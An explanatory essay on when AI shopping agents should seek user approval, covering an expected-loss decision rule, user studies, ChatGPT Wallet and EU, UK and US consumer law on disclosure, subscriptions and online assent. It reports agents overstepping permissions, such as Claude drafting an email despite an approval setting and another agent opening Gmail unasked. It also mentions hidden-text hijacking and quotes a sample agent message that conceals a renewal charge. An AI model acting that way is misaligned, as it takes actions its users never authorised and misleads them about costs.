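2. Does it change her legal rights? Nearly every checkout involves accepting terms, so an agent that stopped for all of them would stop every time. It should stop for terms that go beyond the ordinary purchase, such as an automatic renewal, a minimum contract length or the release of a claim. The law does not let people delegate some acts at all, and the agent must hand those back.
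3. Does it affect other people? A user can accept a risk for herself, but she cannot accept one for her housemate by signing them both up to a broadband contract. The agent needs her approval, and anyone else whom the action would bind must agree too.
4. Can she undo it? The agent should find out who has to act, by what date, and whether the money comes back as cash. A "refundable" ticket that pays out in vouchers is only partly reversible.
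5. What does it cost? The agent should count the whole commitment. A $15 monthly plan with a twelve-month minimum costs $180.

People without technical training seem to sort actions in a similar way. In *Are We There Yet?* (2026), a study of desktop agents for blind users, participants wanted the agent to ask before taking actions that are hard to undo, such as changing settings or deleting files. One said, "I want it to ask me before clicking something important."

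The first three questions can be enough to show that an action needs fresh approval, however small the sum. If an action passes all three, the decision is a trade-off between the loss a mistake would cause and the nuisance of asking for approval.

### A rule for when to ask

Let *p* be the chance that the proposed action is wrong, *d* the chance that the user catches the mistake if the agent asks, *L* the loss if a wrong action goes through, and *c* the cost of interrupting her. If the agent goes ahead without asking, the expected loss is p × L. If it asks, some mistakes still get past her, so the expected loss is p × (1 − d) × L, plus the interruption. Asking is the cheaper course when

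p × d × L > c

Suppose an agent is about to buy a nonrefundable $400 ticket. It picks the wrong flight 2% of the time, and the user would catch the error 70% of the time if asked. Asking takes a minute of her time, which costs 50 cents at $30 an hour. The expected loss that asking prevents, p × d × L, is 0.02 × 0.7 × $400, or $5.60. That is about eleven times the cost of asking, so the agent should ask.

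If the ticket is refundable and a mistake would cost her only $10 in fees and trouble, the same calculation gives 14 cents, so the agent should book it and then tell her. With these values of p and d, the agent should ask first only when the possible loss exceeds about $36.

The 2% error rate and the 70% catch rate are guesses, but neither answer depends much on them. For the nonrefundable ticket, an error rate of only 0.5% and a catch rate of only 30% would still give 60 cents. For the refundable ticket, a 5% error rate and a 90% catch rate would give 45 cents. The guesses matter more for purchases between these two cases.

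The rule is a simple case of comparing expected utilities. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) credit Horvitz with models of this kind for single decisions. They study the harder case of tasks with many steps, where an early mistake spoils the steps after it. In their simulated shopping task, the agent got each of eight steps right 87.5% of the time, so it had only a 34% chance of finishing without an error.

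The researchers first watched eight people supervise real agents. When the result looked wrong, people usually went back to the beginning, searched for the first error, corrected it and waited while the agent redid the rest. They turned this pattern into a formula for expected time. For each point where the agent might stop and ask, the formula adds together the time the user needs to check the work so far and the expected time to find and fix any mistake and redo the work after it. An algorithm then works backwards from the last step to find the stopping points with the lowest total.

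Forty-eight people tried the resulting schedule. They finished in 229 seconds on average, compared with 265 seconds when they checked only at the end, and 39 of them preferred the schedule. Almost all of the benefit came when the error occurred early in the task, where the schedule cut the time by about 29%. When the error came late, the extra checks made the task slightly slower. An agent planning a trip should therefore confirm the dates before it looks for hotels.

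Zhou and colleagues' model minimises time, and in the simulated shop a wrong item took only 20 seconds to redo, whereas a nonrefundable ticket can't be undone. They acknowledge that the model leaves out fees for rescheduling a wrong flight, and they suggest mandatory checks before high-stakes actions as future work. An early check also doesn't replace fresh approval, because a user who agreed to the dates on Monday has not agreed to the fare that the agent found on Tuesday.

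### Where the rule fails

The law sets some minimum consent requirements that no calculation can lower. In the US, for example, an online seller needs a customer's express informed consent before charging her for a plan that renews unless she cancels. An agent can't skip asking for consent just because the plan costs only $3.

The rule also counts only mistakes, so an agent that always guessed correctly would have a p of zero and would never need to ask, even if the user had never agreed to let it buy anything. The rule can therefore help decide whether a permission the user has already given is enough for this purchase, but it cannot replace that permission.

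Each input has a problem. The agent's own estimate of p is least reliable when it matters most, because an agent hijacked by hidden text on a web page may still rate its action as very likely to be right. Records of past errors are a better source. Zhou and colleagues suggest starting from an agent's benchmark accuracy and updating the figure after each success or failure. The value of d depends heavily on the screen the user sees.

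*Approval fatigue* is the tendency to approve without reading after many requests. Because of it, a trivial question can lower d for a serious one later that day. The formula treats each question separately, so it understates the downside of asking often.

Small losses can justify a question if they repeat. If an agent misreads the price of a weekly order and wastes $10 each time, the loss from one order is below the $36 threshold for asking. But if the user checks her card statement only once a month, she loses about $40 before she notices. The agent should therefore judge a standing permission by the loss that could build up before anyone finds the error.

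### When people write their own rules

Users might avoid fatigue by writing their rules once and having software apply them. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this approach in August 2026 with 113 US adults who had no professional background in software. Each supervised an agent through the same simulated day of email, an airport trip and tidying up afterwards. The agent attempted 18 actions, of which 11 served the day's goals and 7 went beyond them, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages.

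One group approved or refused every action. In the second group, a language model let eight of the 18 actions through and passed the other ten, including all seven that overreached, to the participant. The third group wrote standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

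| Who decided | Prompts per person | Overreaching actions blocked | Total time, including writing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user, every time (34 people) | 18.0 | 59.6% | 142 seconds |
| A model, then the user (44 people) | 10.0 | 53.9% | 120 seconds |
| The user's own rules, then the user (35 people) | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 seconds |

The people who wrote rules saw fewer prompts but blocked the least overreach. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than the people who were asked to approve every action. They also blocked 14.5 points less than the model-assisted group, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The time they saved was too small to be reliable.

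The main reason is that participants mostly declined to decide in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and 16 of the 35 participants chose it for all four categories. Under these rules, they were asked about 199 overreaching actions and approved 133. "Allow" rules let only 15 through automatically, while "never" rules stopped 31.

It is less clear why the people who had written rules approved so readily. They accepted 67% of the overreaching actions they saw, compared with 40% among people who were asked to approve every action. The strictest participants had already blocked some actions with "never", so the prompts may have gone to more permissive people. That can't be the whole explanation, because their blocking rate in the table includes those automatic blocks and is still the lowest. People who had written rules may have assumed that the system had already filtered out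 anything bad, but Yan's data can't confirm this.

"Ask" was a reasonable choice for "spend money", because that category covered both the airport ride that the task required and the lounge pass that it did not. Neither "allow" nor "never" would have been right for both. Every action involving private information overreached, so "never" would have blocked nothing the task required. Participants did not know this when they wrote the rule, and only 10 of 35 chose "never".

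The study was a simulation with no real money at stake, and its four categories were crude. Yan also added people to the rule-writing group after random assignment had ended, although the result was similar among the randomised participants alone. Narrower rules that specify amounts and name recipients might work better. Yan suggests that an agent could notice when a user keeps approving messages to the same person and offer a rule for that person alone.

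The study also shows why the agent should check the instruction before it considers the cost. In the group that approved everything, 22 of 34 people refused $12 travel insurance that nobody had asked for. For such an extra, p × d is therefore about 0.65, and the expected saving from asking is nearly $8. This makes it well worth asking about a $12 extra that she never requested, even though it isn't worth asking about a $10 risk on a ticket that she did request.

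Software also has to recognise which actions a rule covers. Yan built a prototype in which a language model reads the description of each of an agent's tools and labels it by type of action, such as spending or deleting. The labels matched people's judgement of the main action for 90% of 100 new tools. But when Yan simulated a "never" rule for each type of action, the prototype failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have stopped. Sending uncertain cases to the user reduced this to 11%. Yan concludes that the prototype is not reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own.

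### Permission systems in research and in products

Researchers have proposed many other ways to let users set limits. Michael and Roesner (July 2026) reviewed 21 of them in *How Agents Ask for Permission* and tried out five commercial agents. For each proposed system, they recorded how users state their permissions, how software turns those statements into internal rules, and how it enforces them.

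The 21 systems reviewed pursue three aims between them. Twelve try to save users effort, for instance by accepting rules in plain language or predicting what the user would want. Eleven express the rules in a formal language so that their meaning is exact. Twelve enforce the rules without relying on an AI model's judgement, which makes the result predictable. None of the systems fully achieves all three aims.

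Only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later. This is a serious gap for binding actions, because a standing permission that a user can't withdraw may still authorise purchases long after her circumstances have changed.

The commercial agents were Claude, Claude Cowork, ChatGPT's chat and agent modes, and Codex. Michael and Roesner tested them in late May and early June 2026, so some details have probably changed. They found that the products tended either to request approval constantly or to leave decisions to an AI reviewer that users could barely see or control. ChatGPT's chat mode required approval for every action that had a permission setting and offered no way to approve anything in advance. Its agent mode, which works in a remote browser, had no permission settings and opened Gmail without requesting approval.

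Claude created an email draft without asking, even though its "Needs approval" setting was on. When the researchers asked why, it replied that it had inferred permission from their request. An email draft isn't binding, but if an agent inferred permission to pay in the same way, it would make a payment without the fresh approval the user had chosen to require. Claude Cowork let users grant access to a folder, but the researchers found no way to revoke it within the app, and old sessions kept that access.

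### ChatGPT Wallet and Visa's limits

A payment system avoids some of these problems because it can block a payment. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet for its personal agents, called "dots", on November 13, 2026, starting with adult ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the US. *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes it as the first wallet that requires a security check for every purchase and lets agents pay without access to the user's actual card details.

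In ChatGPT Wallet, the user adds a card once. Before each purchase, she reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves with Face ID, a fingerprint or a similar check. Pogorelec (2026) explains in *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* that the payment network then issues a substitute card number with its own security code and expiry date. Until then, the agent cannot pay through the wallet, even if it has concluded that it has permission. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* that each approval also creates a record of what the user allowed the agent to buy.

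This is a fairly strict form of fresh approval, though not necessarily informed consent. A fingerprint proves who approved but not that she read anything, and the details she reviews don't include the refund terms, at least in these accounts.

OpenAI does not intend to keep asking users to approve every purchase. *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) reports that the company expects users to "delegate purchases entirely to their agent" by setting spending limits, categories or time periods and approving those purchases in advance. Starting with a check on every purchase makes sense for a new product because nobody yet knows how often the agents err, and the early approvals and refusals will provide some evidence.

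In June 2026, Visa, one of OpenAI's partners, described similar controls on agents' transactions, such as "spending limits, merchant categories or required approvals". In a separate account, Visa said that the consumer or business would set these controls, including the thresholds above which the agent must ask for approval. Fortune (2026) also mentions a list of approved merchants, and explains that banks and retailers want such controls because a customer might overspend, the agent might buy the wrong item, or the customer might deny having authorised a purchase.

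These limits are easy to enforce because a payment network already handles the amount and merchant for each transaction. But they cover cost much better than reversibility or legal rights. Suppose the traveller allows her agent to spend up to $500 on travel with two named airlines. The nonrefundable ticket is within those limits, and so is a $30 flight-discount club membership that renews each year, if the airline sells it. The agent, or software that reads the terms, has to identify such conditions before payment.

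A seller may also reject a purchase that the user has authorised. In the week the wallet launched, United Airlines announced that it would block agents from booking tickets, and OpenAI warned that fraud systems may reject legitimate purchases by agents.

### Asking every time or deciding in advance

Asking every time is hardest to justify for small purchases. With the figures above, asking about 30 $4 household items a month would take $15 worth of the user's attention and prevent $1.68 of expected loss. One person Zhou and colleagues interviewed said that if every step needed checking, "I'd rather do it myself".

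One argument for asking every time, apart from the money at risk, is that consent in advance covers purchases the user has not seen and may not have imagined. The shop may substitute another product, or the price may double and still fall below her limit. It can then be hard to say that she authorised that particular purchase, even though she authorised a class of purchases.

Yan found that people who were asked to approve every action still let through 40% of the ones that overreached, so approving each action protects users less than its defenders hope. But most people who could decide in advance chose not to, which is a problem for anyone who expects standing permission to replace individual requests for approval.

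An agent can resolve much of the disagreement over advance consent by asking which facts the user can know beforehand. Someone who reorders the same coffee from the same shop already knows the product, the seller and the usual price, so her advance consent is about as well informed as fresh approval would be. Flight times and refund terms differ between offers, and the user cannot know them until the agent has found a ticket. Standing permission therefore suits purchases whose material information stays the same, and it should stop applying when any of that information changes.

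A standing permission should state:

- what the agent may buy, and from whom
- the most it may spend on one purchase and in total over a month
- which terms the user accepts, for example "only if I can cancel for a full refund"
- when the permission ends, and how she can withdraw it sooner

People most easily forget the terms and the end date, because a spending limit feels like enough. Payment companies are developing *mandates*, which are signed digital records of what a user has authorised an agent to buy or pay. Mandates can carry such limits to the seller.

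There is also a useful middle course between asking first and acting silently. For reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel, or a way to undo the action afterwards. For example, an agent could book a refundable hotel room, tell the user at once and give the last date for free cancellation. Actions the user can't undo should still require fresh approval.

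### The UK regulator's shopping agent

In March 2026, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law in the UK, published *Agentic AI and consumers*. The paper includes a case study of a personal shopping and finance agent. According to the law firm Ashurst, this agent monitors prices, negotiates offers and switches providers, and the CMA uses it to illustrate benefits, risks and safeguards. The case study is a good test for the sorting procedure because the tasks sound alike but need different kinds of consent.

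Monitoring prices binds nobody, so the user's general instruction is enough. The user can give standing permission to negotiate, as long as the agent can't accept an offer. The agent should tell the provider that only the user can accept, so that the provider has no grounds to claim the agent had apparent authority.

Switching normally needs fresh approval because it ends one contract and starts another, and a cheaper tariff can still be a worse deal. If a new broadband contract saves £8 a month for a year but leaving the old one costs £120, the user loses £24. UK consumers usually have 14 days to cancel a contract made online, but cancelling would not restore the old tariff or refund the exit fee. A user could authorise switching in advance if she set a minimum saving after all fees and a maximum contract length.

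Bristows, another law firm, asks what happens when an agent puts commercial incentives ahead of the consumer's interests. Such incentives mean that p in the decision rule may be higher than the supplier admits. If the agent's supplier earns a commission on each switch, a recommendation to switch is weaker evidence that switching is right, and the agent should show the user the commission when it asks for approval.

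Ashurst also reports that businesses should not overstate what an agent can do, and that they remain accountable if it does something illegal. A supplier that promises to ask users before every purchase therefore needs to make sure its agent always does.

### Which approval each action needs

The same procedure works for a company's agent, with the company as the principal that sets the limits. A company can give its agent standing permission to grant refunds, but the company cannot consent to a new charge on a customer's behalf. The table applies when the user has given the agent a clear instruction and the law requires nothing stricter.

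| Action | What decides it | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing prices or filling a basket | Binds nobody | None beyond the instruction |
| Reordering the same $4 batteries from the same shop | Small loss, familiar terms | Standing permission with a monthly limit |
| Booking a requested hotel room with free cancellation | Easy to undo | The instruction, plus immediate notice with the cancellation date |
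| Buying a requested $400 ticket with no refund | Hard to undo, large loss | Fresh approval that shows the refund term |
| Adding $12 travel insurance that nobody requested | Outside the instruction | Fresh approval, or leave it out |
| Starting a free trial that becomes a paid plan | Continuing obligation | Fresh approval that shows the later price |
| Making a routine purchase after the price or terms change | No longer what the user agreed to | Fresh approval |
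| Negotiating with a broadband provider | Binds nobody if the agent can't accept | Standing permission to negotiate only |
| Switching broadband provider | Exit fees, new contract | Fresh approval, or standing permission that fixes the saving and contract length |
| Signing up a housemate for a shared contract | Binds someone else | Fresh approval from both people |
| Giving up a legal claim | Loss of a right | Fresh approval at least; some acts the user must do herself |
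| Company's agent: granting a refund that the written policy allows | Within the company's own limits | Standing permission from the company, with a separate eligibility check |
| Company's agent: making an exception to the policy | Outside those limits | Fresh approval from a member of staff |
| Company's agent: adding a paid service to a customer's account | Binds the customer | Fresh approval from the customer |

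## What to disclose and confirm before a purchase or subscription

When an agent asks for fresh approval, the user can judge only what it shows her. For most purchases, she needs to see the seller, the item, the total price, the delivery date, the refund and cancellation terms, the date and amount of any renewal, and any difference between the offer and her instruction.

Sellers already have to provide most of these disclosures. In the EU, the main source is the Consumer Rights Directive of 2011, which member states have written into national law. The UK adopted the same rules in its Consumer Contracts Regulations 2013 and later passed the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 (DMCC Act), which bans unfair commercial practices. US federal law is less detailed. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive practices, and the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence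 Act of 2010 (ROSCA) covers subscriptions sold online.

| What the user needs to see | Source in the EU and UK | Source in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Seller | Directive and Regulations; DMCC Act when a trader shows a product with its price | ROSCA for another company's add-on offer after checkout; otherwise section 5, if hiding the name would mislead |
| Item and its main features | Same laws, directly before the order | Section 5; ROSCA for subscriptions |
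| Total price, with tax and delivery | Same laws, directly before the order | Section 5; a 2025 federal rule requires a full upfront price only for event tickets and short-term lodging |
| Delivery date | Directive and Regulations | A federal rule requires a reasonable basis for the promised date, or for shipping within 30 days if the seller promises none |
| Refund and cancellation terms | Directive and Regulations, including any 14-day right to withdraw | Mostly state law; ROSCA for subscriptions |
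| Renewal date and amount | Directive and Regulations: length of the contract, cost per billing period, how to end it | ROSCA and section 5 |
| Departure from the instruction | Agency law; DMCC Act if the departure misleads | Agency law; section 5 if the departure misleads |

Only the agent can tell the user that a purchase departs from her instruction, because the seller never saw the instruction. Agency law requires a human agent to make reasonable efforts to pass on facts that the principal would want. Software has no legal duties, so its supplier has to build this disclosure in. CMS's *AI shopping agents* warns suppliers that they may commit a misleading practice under the DMCC Act if an agent gets the consumer's instructions wrong and she buys something she would otherwise have refused. The same applies if the agent hides that a seller paid to have its product promoted. The message to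 the user should state any departure first, because a user who assumes that the agent followed her instruction won't look for one.

The DMCC Act can also apply to an ordinary recommendation. In CMS's example, an agent offers to buy an espresso machine for £200. Because the offer includes a price, the agent should give the machine's main features, the total price, the seller's identity and any right to cancel. The agent's supplier may break the law by leaving out these details, even if no consumer is harmed.

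In August 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed a policy on personalised pricing. According to ABC News' *FTC proposal would require retailers to be transparent about personalized pricing* (2026), companies that secretly vary prices according to what they think a customer will pay could face federal charges. An agent that tells a shop "my user will pay up to $500" gives it the information to set such a price, so the agent should keep the limit private. If the seller discloses that a price is personalised, the agent should tell the user.

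### The order button in the EU and the UK

Article 8 of the EU directive requires the trader to show the consumer the main features, the total price and, for a continuing contract, its length directly before she places an online order. She must then explicitly acknowledge that the order obliges her to pay. If she does this by pressing a button, its label must be "order with obligation to pay" or an equally clear phrase. If the trader breaks this rule, the contract doesn't bind her.

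The EU's Court of Justice has applied the rule strictly. In *Fuhrmann-2* (2022), a man reserved four hotel rooms in Germany through Booking.com by pressing a button that meant "complete booking". He never arrived, and the hotel billed him €2,240. The court held that only the words on the button count, however clear the rest of the page is, and left a German court to decide whether "booking" implies payment in everyday speech. In *Conny* (2024), it held that the rule applies even when the customer owes money only if a later condition is met. A button marked "Start free trial" is therefore risky when the trial turns into a paid plan.

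The button rule covers passenger transport, but the 14-day right to withdraw does not. If the traveller had bought her $480 ticket from an EU airline's site, she could have contested a badly labelled button but could not have returned the ticket just because her meeting moved. Since June 2026, EU law has required online traders to provide a withdrawal function for contracts that carry the right, on the same interface used to make the contract. An agent should save the function's location with the receipt.

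The UK's 2013 Regulations contain the same button rule, and "Buy now" satisfies it. CMS points out that this duty falls on the retailer, not the agent's supplier. But the retailer doesn't control the agent's screens, so a supplier whose design prevents the retailer from complying may itself be committing an unfair practice. CMS advises suppliers to show the retailer's information, ask for confirmation and label any payment button clearly. The agent's button should therefore read "Buy for £200" rather than "Continue".

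The DMCC Act also sets stricter rules for subscriptions. Sellers will have to set out the key terms separately from other information, send reminders before certain payments, and offer a second 14-day cooling-off period when a free trial becomes a paid plan. The start date depends on regulations, and ministers have moved the planned date from spring 2026 to autumn 2026 at the earliest. The 2013 Regulations apply to any contract made before the new rules take effect. Meeting the stricter standard early has no downside for an agent, since the reminders and the separate list of terms are good practice anyway.

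### Subscriptions in the United States

A *negative option* is a sales term that lets a seller treat a customer's silence as acceptance. A free trial that becomes a paid plan unless she cancels is a common example. The United States Code's *Negative option marketing on the Internet* (2021), which is the central section of ROSCA, makes it unlawful to charge a consumer online in this way unless the seller meets three conditions:

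1. It clearly and conspicuously discloses all material terms, in text, before it obtains her billing information.
2. It obtains her express informed consent before it charges her.
3. It provides simple ways for her to stop the recurring charges.

A company's agent that sells subscriptions has to disclose all the material terms before it obtains a customer's billing information. According to the Federal Trade Commission's *Stipulated Final Order*, a court found on September 17, 2025, that Amazon had not done this for its Prime subscription. Amazon had argued that it disclosed the terms at the same moment as it obtained consent to use the billing information. Value Added Resource's *FTC Secures Key Pretrial Win In Amazon Prime Dark Patterns Lawsuit* quotes Judge John Chun's answer that "no reasonable jury could find in favor of Amazon" on that evidence.

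Chun left the rest of the case to a jury, but Amazon settled within days of the trial's start, according to Bloomberg Government's *Amazon to Pay $2.5 Billion Over Prime Subscriptions*. Amazon maintained that it had always followed the law. The Federal Trade Commission announced a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds for an estimated 35 million customers. Amazon must now disclose the cost of Prime, the date and frequency of charges, whether the subscription renews and how to cancel. It must also replace a button that read "No, I don't want Free Shipping" with a clear button for declining Prime.

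The order of the steps also matters for a user's agent, because it often has a stored card and can enter the number before anyone has read the terms. The agent should read the renewal terms, show them to the user and get her approval before releasing the card. ChatGPT Wallet issues its substitute card number after the user approves, but this helps with subscriptions only if the approval screen includes the renewal terms.

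ROSCA doesn't list the material terms a seller must disclose, but the FTC gave its interpretation in the *Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Negative Option Marketing* (Federal Register, 2021). At a minimum, the seller must disclose that the offer is a negative option, what it costs in total and how to cancel. According to the National Law Review, the statement also requires the seller to disclose the deadline for stopping further charges and to have the customer accept the renewal separately from the rest of the transaction. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Clear, Consensual, Easy* explains that the renewal terms belong right beside the consent button, while other material terms must appear before the customer adds the item to the cart. The statement does not bind courts, but it shows what the FTC is likely to challenge.

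The FTC's own subscription rule adds very little. The agency adopted it in 1973 for clubs that send a product each month unless the member declines, and FTC staff estimated that only 25 sellers were subject to it in 2024 (Federal Trade Commission, *Rule Concerning the Use of Prenotification Negative Option Plans*, 2026). In October 2024, the FTC extended the rule to every kind of negative option. The amended version, known as the click-to-cancel rule, would have required sellers to make cancelling at least as easy as signing up. A federal appeals court struck it down on July 8, 2025, six days before companies had to comply, because the FTC had skipped a required economic analysis (Rijo, *Explaining negative option billing*, 2026).

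In March 2026 the FTC restarted its rulemaking by asking for public comments. It may keep the old rule, revive parts of the 2024 version or do something else (Subscription Insider, *FTC Restarts Negative Option Rulemaking After Click-to-Cancel Vacatur*). The previous attempt took five years from the same stage, so in December 2026 sellers of online subscriptions still have to comply mainly with ROSCA and section 5, together with state and local law. Since October 1, for example, New York City has required subscriptions to be as easy to cancel as to start (Hanford-Ostmann and Barrett, 2026, *NYC's click-to-cancel rule takes effect Oct. 1*). Recurring charges to a debit card or bank account also need the consumer's written authorisation under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, so an agent should check which kind of card it is about to use.

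### What American courts require of online assent

A seller can disclose its price clearly and still fail to bind the customer to its other terms, such as an arbitration clause. US courts ask whether the customer had reasonably conspicuous notice of those terms and took an action that unambiguously showed agreement.

The test goes back to *Specht v. Netscape* (2002). Visitors to Netscape's website pressed a "Download" button to get a free program, but they would see the invitation to review the licence terms only if they scrolled past the button. When some sued over privacy, Netscape relied on the licence's arbitration clause. The federal appeals court in New York refused to enforce the clause because a reasonably careful person would not have known the terms existed.

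In *Berman v. Freedom Financial* (2022), a website placed the notice "I understand and agree to the Terms & Conditions" above a "continue" button, in tiny grey type with links in the same grey. The Ninth Circuit appeals court found the notice too faint. It also held that clicking the button did not show agreement, because users weren't told that it would. The court said the site could easily have fixed this by telling users that by clicking "continue" they agreed to the terms.

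In *Chabolla v. ClassPass* (2025), the court ruled that sign-up screens had not bound a customer to arbitrate because of a similar mismatch between a sentence and its button. Katherine Chabolla had signed up for a trial subscription to ClassPass, which sells access to gym classes. ClassPass stopped charging her when gyms closed during the pandemic and resumed when they reopened. She sued over the charges, and the ruling let her claim proceed. One judge dissented, warning that the decision would leave websites unsure which designs were safe.

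When a company's agent signs people up in conversation, their replies can be ambiguous. If the agent describes a plan and the customer types "sounds good", she may mean only that she likes the description. The agent should tell her both what action will sign her up and what she is agreeing to, with a prompt such as "Press 'Subscribe' to pay $14.99 a month and accept these terms." A user's agent should do the same when it asks for approval, so that it doesn't mistake interest for consent.

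### Undoing a mistake under UETA section 10

Some mistakes will get past any confirmation. Section 10 of UETA, the model statute on electronic transactions, lets an individual undo certain ones. West Virginia Code's *Effect of change or error* is one state's version. The individual may avoid the effect of an electronic record if it resulted from an error that she made in dealing with another person's electronic agent, and that agent gave her no opportunity to prevent or correct the error. When she learns of the error, she must also:

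- promptly tell the other party about it, and that she did not intend to be bound
- take reasonable steps to return what she received, or destroy it if the other party asks
- not have used it or benefited from it.

Suppose a customer wants 10 mugs but types "100" to a shop's chatbot, which places the order at once. Section 10 lets her undo the order if she acts quickly and sends the unused mugs back, and the shop can't remove this right in its terms. She would not have this right under section 10 if the chatbot had first shown her "100 mugs, $1,500" and waited for her to confirm. The statute's drafters suggested this kind of confirmation screen in their comments. An agent that asks for confirmation therefore protects customers and gives its company some legal protection.

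Several commentators think the right to reverse a transaction extends to mistakes by the user's own agent. Stern and Greenwood, in *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, imagine a shopping assistant that buys 100 self-heating mugs instead of one. They write that customers can reverse a transaction if the assistant gave them no means to prevent or correct the error. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* takes a similar view and adds that this is true "even if the user made the error".

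This part of section 10 covers only errors by the user. The drafters' comments limit it to human error and treat a mistake by an electronic agent as a system error, which falls under other rules. The statute also requires that the other party's machine gave no chance to correct the error. In the mug example, the user's own assistant made the mistake, and the shop's checkout probably displayed the quantity and let the assistant change it.

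The best argument for the wider reading is that section 9 treats the acts of a person's electronic agent as her own, so perhaps the assistant's errors are hers too. But section 9 attributes records and signatures, and the comments on section 10 deliberately separate human errors from machine errors. Even a court that accepted the argument would have to ask whether the shop had offered a chance to correct the order. A normal checkout page does, so the user would still lose in most cases.

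A user might also make a typing error while instructing an assistant that its supplier runs, so that she is dealing with "another person's" electronic agent. Section 10 doesn't help her if the assistant is independent of the seller, because the remedy assumes that the assistant's owner also received the order and can take the goods back. The remedy works well when a shop supplies the assistant, so a shop that does this should expect customers to use section 10 against it.

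Proskauer, more cautiously, says only that section 10 may be relevant to misunderstood prompts and hallucinations, depending on whether the parties had agreed on a security procedure. A separate part of section 10 covers such procedures, and it is a more promising route for errors by the user's agent. If both sides agreed to use a procedure for detecting changes or errors but only one followed it, the side that followed it can avoid an erroneous record that the procedure would have caught. According to the comments, this covers machine errors as well as human ones. Suppose a shop and a user agree that any order above $200 needs a code from her phone. If her agent orders 100 mugs by mistake and the shop ships them without asking for the code, she has a good case for avoiding the order.

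Without such an agreement, she has to rely on the ordinary law of mistake, which usually requires that the seller knew or had reason to know of the error, or that enforcing the contract would be unconscionable. Stern and Greenwood describe an agent that books a hotel in Paris, France, for a conference in Paris, Texas. The hotel would normally have no reason to suspect the mistake, but it might if the agent had mentioned the Texas conference in the booking note.

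Stern and Greenwood recommend that suppliers let users review and correct a transaction before it is final. This is good advice even though their reading of the statute is doubtful. The advice matters more under the narrower reading, because a user who can't undo her agent's mistake has to catch it before the transaction is final.

### Whether telling the agent counts as telling the user

Lawyers disagree about whether a seller has informed the consumer if it displays every required fact on a page that only the consumer's agent reads.

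CMS thinks it might be enough for the retailer to give the required information to the consumer's agent. It imagines a consumer who tells her agent to buy a blue XL T-shirt from any store for £30 to £40, without asking to approve the final choice. The UK's information rules arguably make little sense here, since she has chosen not to look. If the software is acting as her personal agent, regulators could accept disclosure to it instead, much as a shop can deal with someone's assistant. Agency law offers some support. Notice to a human agent about a matter within the agent's authority generally counts as notice to the principal, so that people can't escape inconvenient terms by sending someone else to read them.

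The law firm Pinsent Masons reaches the opposite conclusion in *Retailers need to respond to the rise of agentic AI in commerce*. It argues that UK law requires the consumer to understand the key information when the contract forms, so telling the software is probably not enough. It recommends that retailers require agents to confirm that the consumer has understood the terms. Rida (2025) argues similarly in *When an AI Agent Says ‘I Agree,’ Who’s Consenting?* that, under European law, a user's agent can bind her only if the seller follows the usual steps of providing information, a chance to correct errors, and confirmation. Rida adds that the standard remains that of a human consumer, whether or not software assists her.

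Pinsent Masons and CMS both overstate their cases. Pinsent Masons' requirement of actual understanding goes beyond the text of the UK Regulations, which require clear and comprehensible information. A consumer who ignores a clear page can still be bound. CMS compares an AI agent with a human assistant and assumes that the assistant would mention a surprising term, but an AI agent may not. The rule about notice to agents also fits poorly if the law treats the software as a tool.

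Whether telling the agent counts as telling the consumer probably depends on the rule. It is usually enough to form a contract, since UETA allows two programs to agree on terms that no individual has reviewed. Whether it satisfies a seller's duty to give information is arguable. ROSCA is the hardest case for sellers, because it requires "a consumer's express informed consent", and a consumer whose agent did not pass on the renewal price was not informed. She might have consented in advance if she had told the agent to accept monthly plans up to $15 that she can cancel at any time. A general instruction to "find me an app" would not be enough.

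A seller can't see whether an agent passed any information on to the user, and a message from the agent that "the user has understood" proves only that the agent sent it. Evidence directly from the user, such as a mandate she signed after seeing the renewal terms, is much better. The agent should also keep the seller's terms where she can find them. When another law requires information in writing, UETA requires an electronic version that the recipient can retain, so an agent that discards the terms after reading them creates a needless problem for both sides.

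### A free trial that renews at $14.99 a month

On December 7, a user tells her agent: "Get me a free video editor for my holiday clips." The agent finds a service with a 14-day free trial. The service's sign-up page states, in small type beside the card fields, that the plan then costs $14.99 a month. The FTC made a similar complaint about JustAnswer, a question-and-answer site. According to Rijo, the agency alleged in January 2026 that the site advertised access for one to five dollars and charged up to $125 a month, with the fee in smaller type between the card fields and the confirmation button. An agent can read small type without difficulty, so it has no excuse for leaving the price out of a message like this one:

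> I found a great video editor, and your free trial is ready. Shall I start it?

Every word is true, and the user says yes. The agent enters her card number and accepts the terms. On December 21 the service charges her $14.99, and she probably owes it under contract law. Section 10 of UETA won't help, because she made no error in dealing with the seller's website. She could argue that the seller never obtained her informed consent under ROSCA, but the seller would reply that it told her agent. A sound confirmation would have avoided the dispute:

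> **This is not a free editor. It is free for 14 days, then costs $14.99 a month.**
>
> Seller: Northlight Video Ltd.
>
> Item: Standard plan. Videos made during the trial carry a watermark.
>
> Price: $0 today. $14.99 on December 21 and every month after that, tax included, until you cancel ($179.88 a year).
>
> Access: immediately, online.
>
> To avoid the first charge: cancel by December 20 under Account, then Plan.
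>
> Refunds: none for a month that has already started.
>
> Card: Visa ending 4417.
>
> [Start trial, then pay $14.99 a month] [Don't start]

The first line shows how the order departs from the user's instruction, and the button states the obligation to pay. The table shows what the user could lose if the agent left out any one fact. It values her time at $30 an hour. The losses overlap, so adding them would count some twice.

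| Omission | What could happen | Cost to the user |
|---|---|---|
| The editor isn't free | She would have chosen a free one, and notices the charge after three months | $44.97 |
| Monthly amount | She expects to pay $5 and keeps the plan for a year | $119.88 more than expected |
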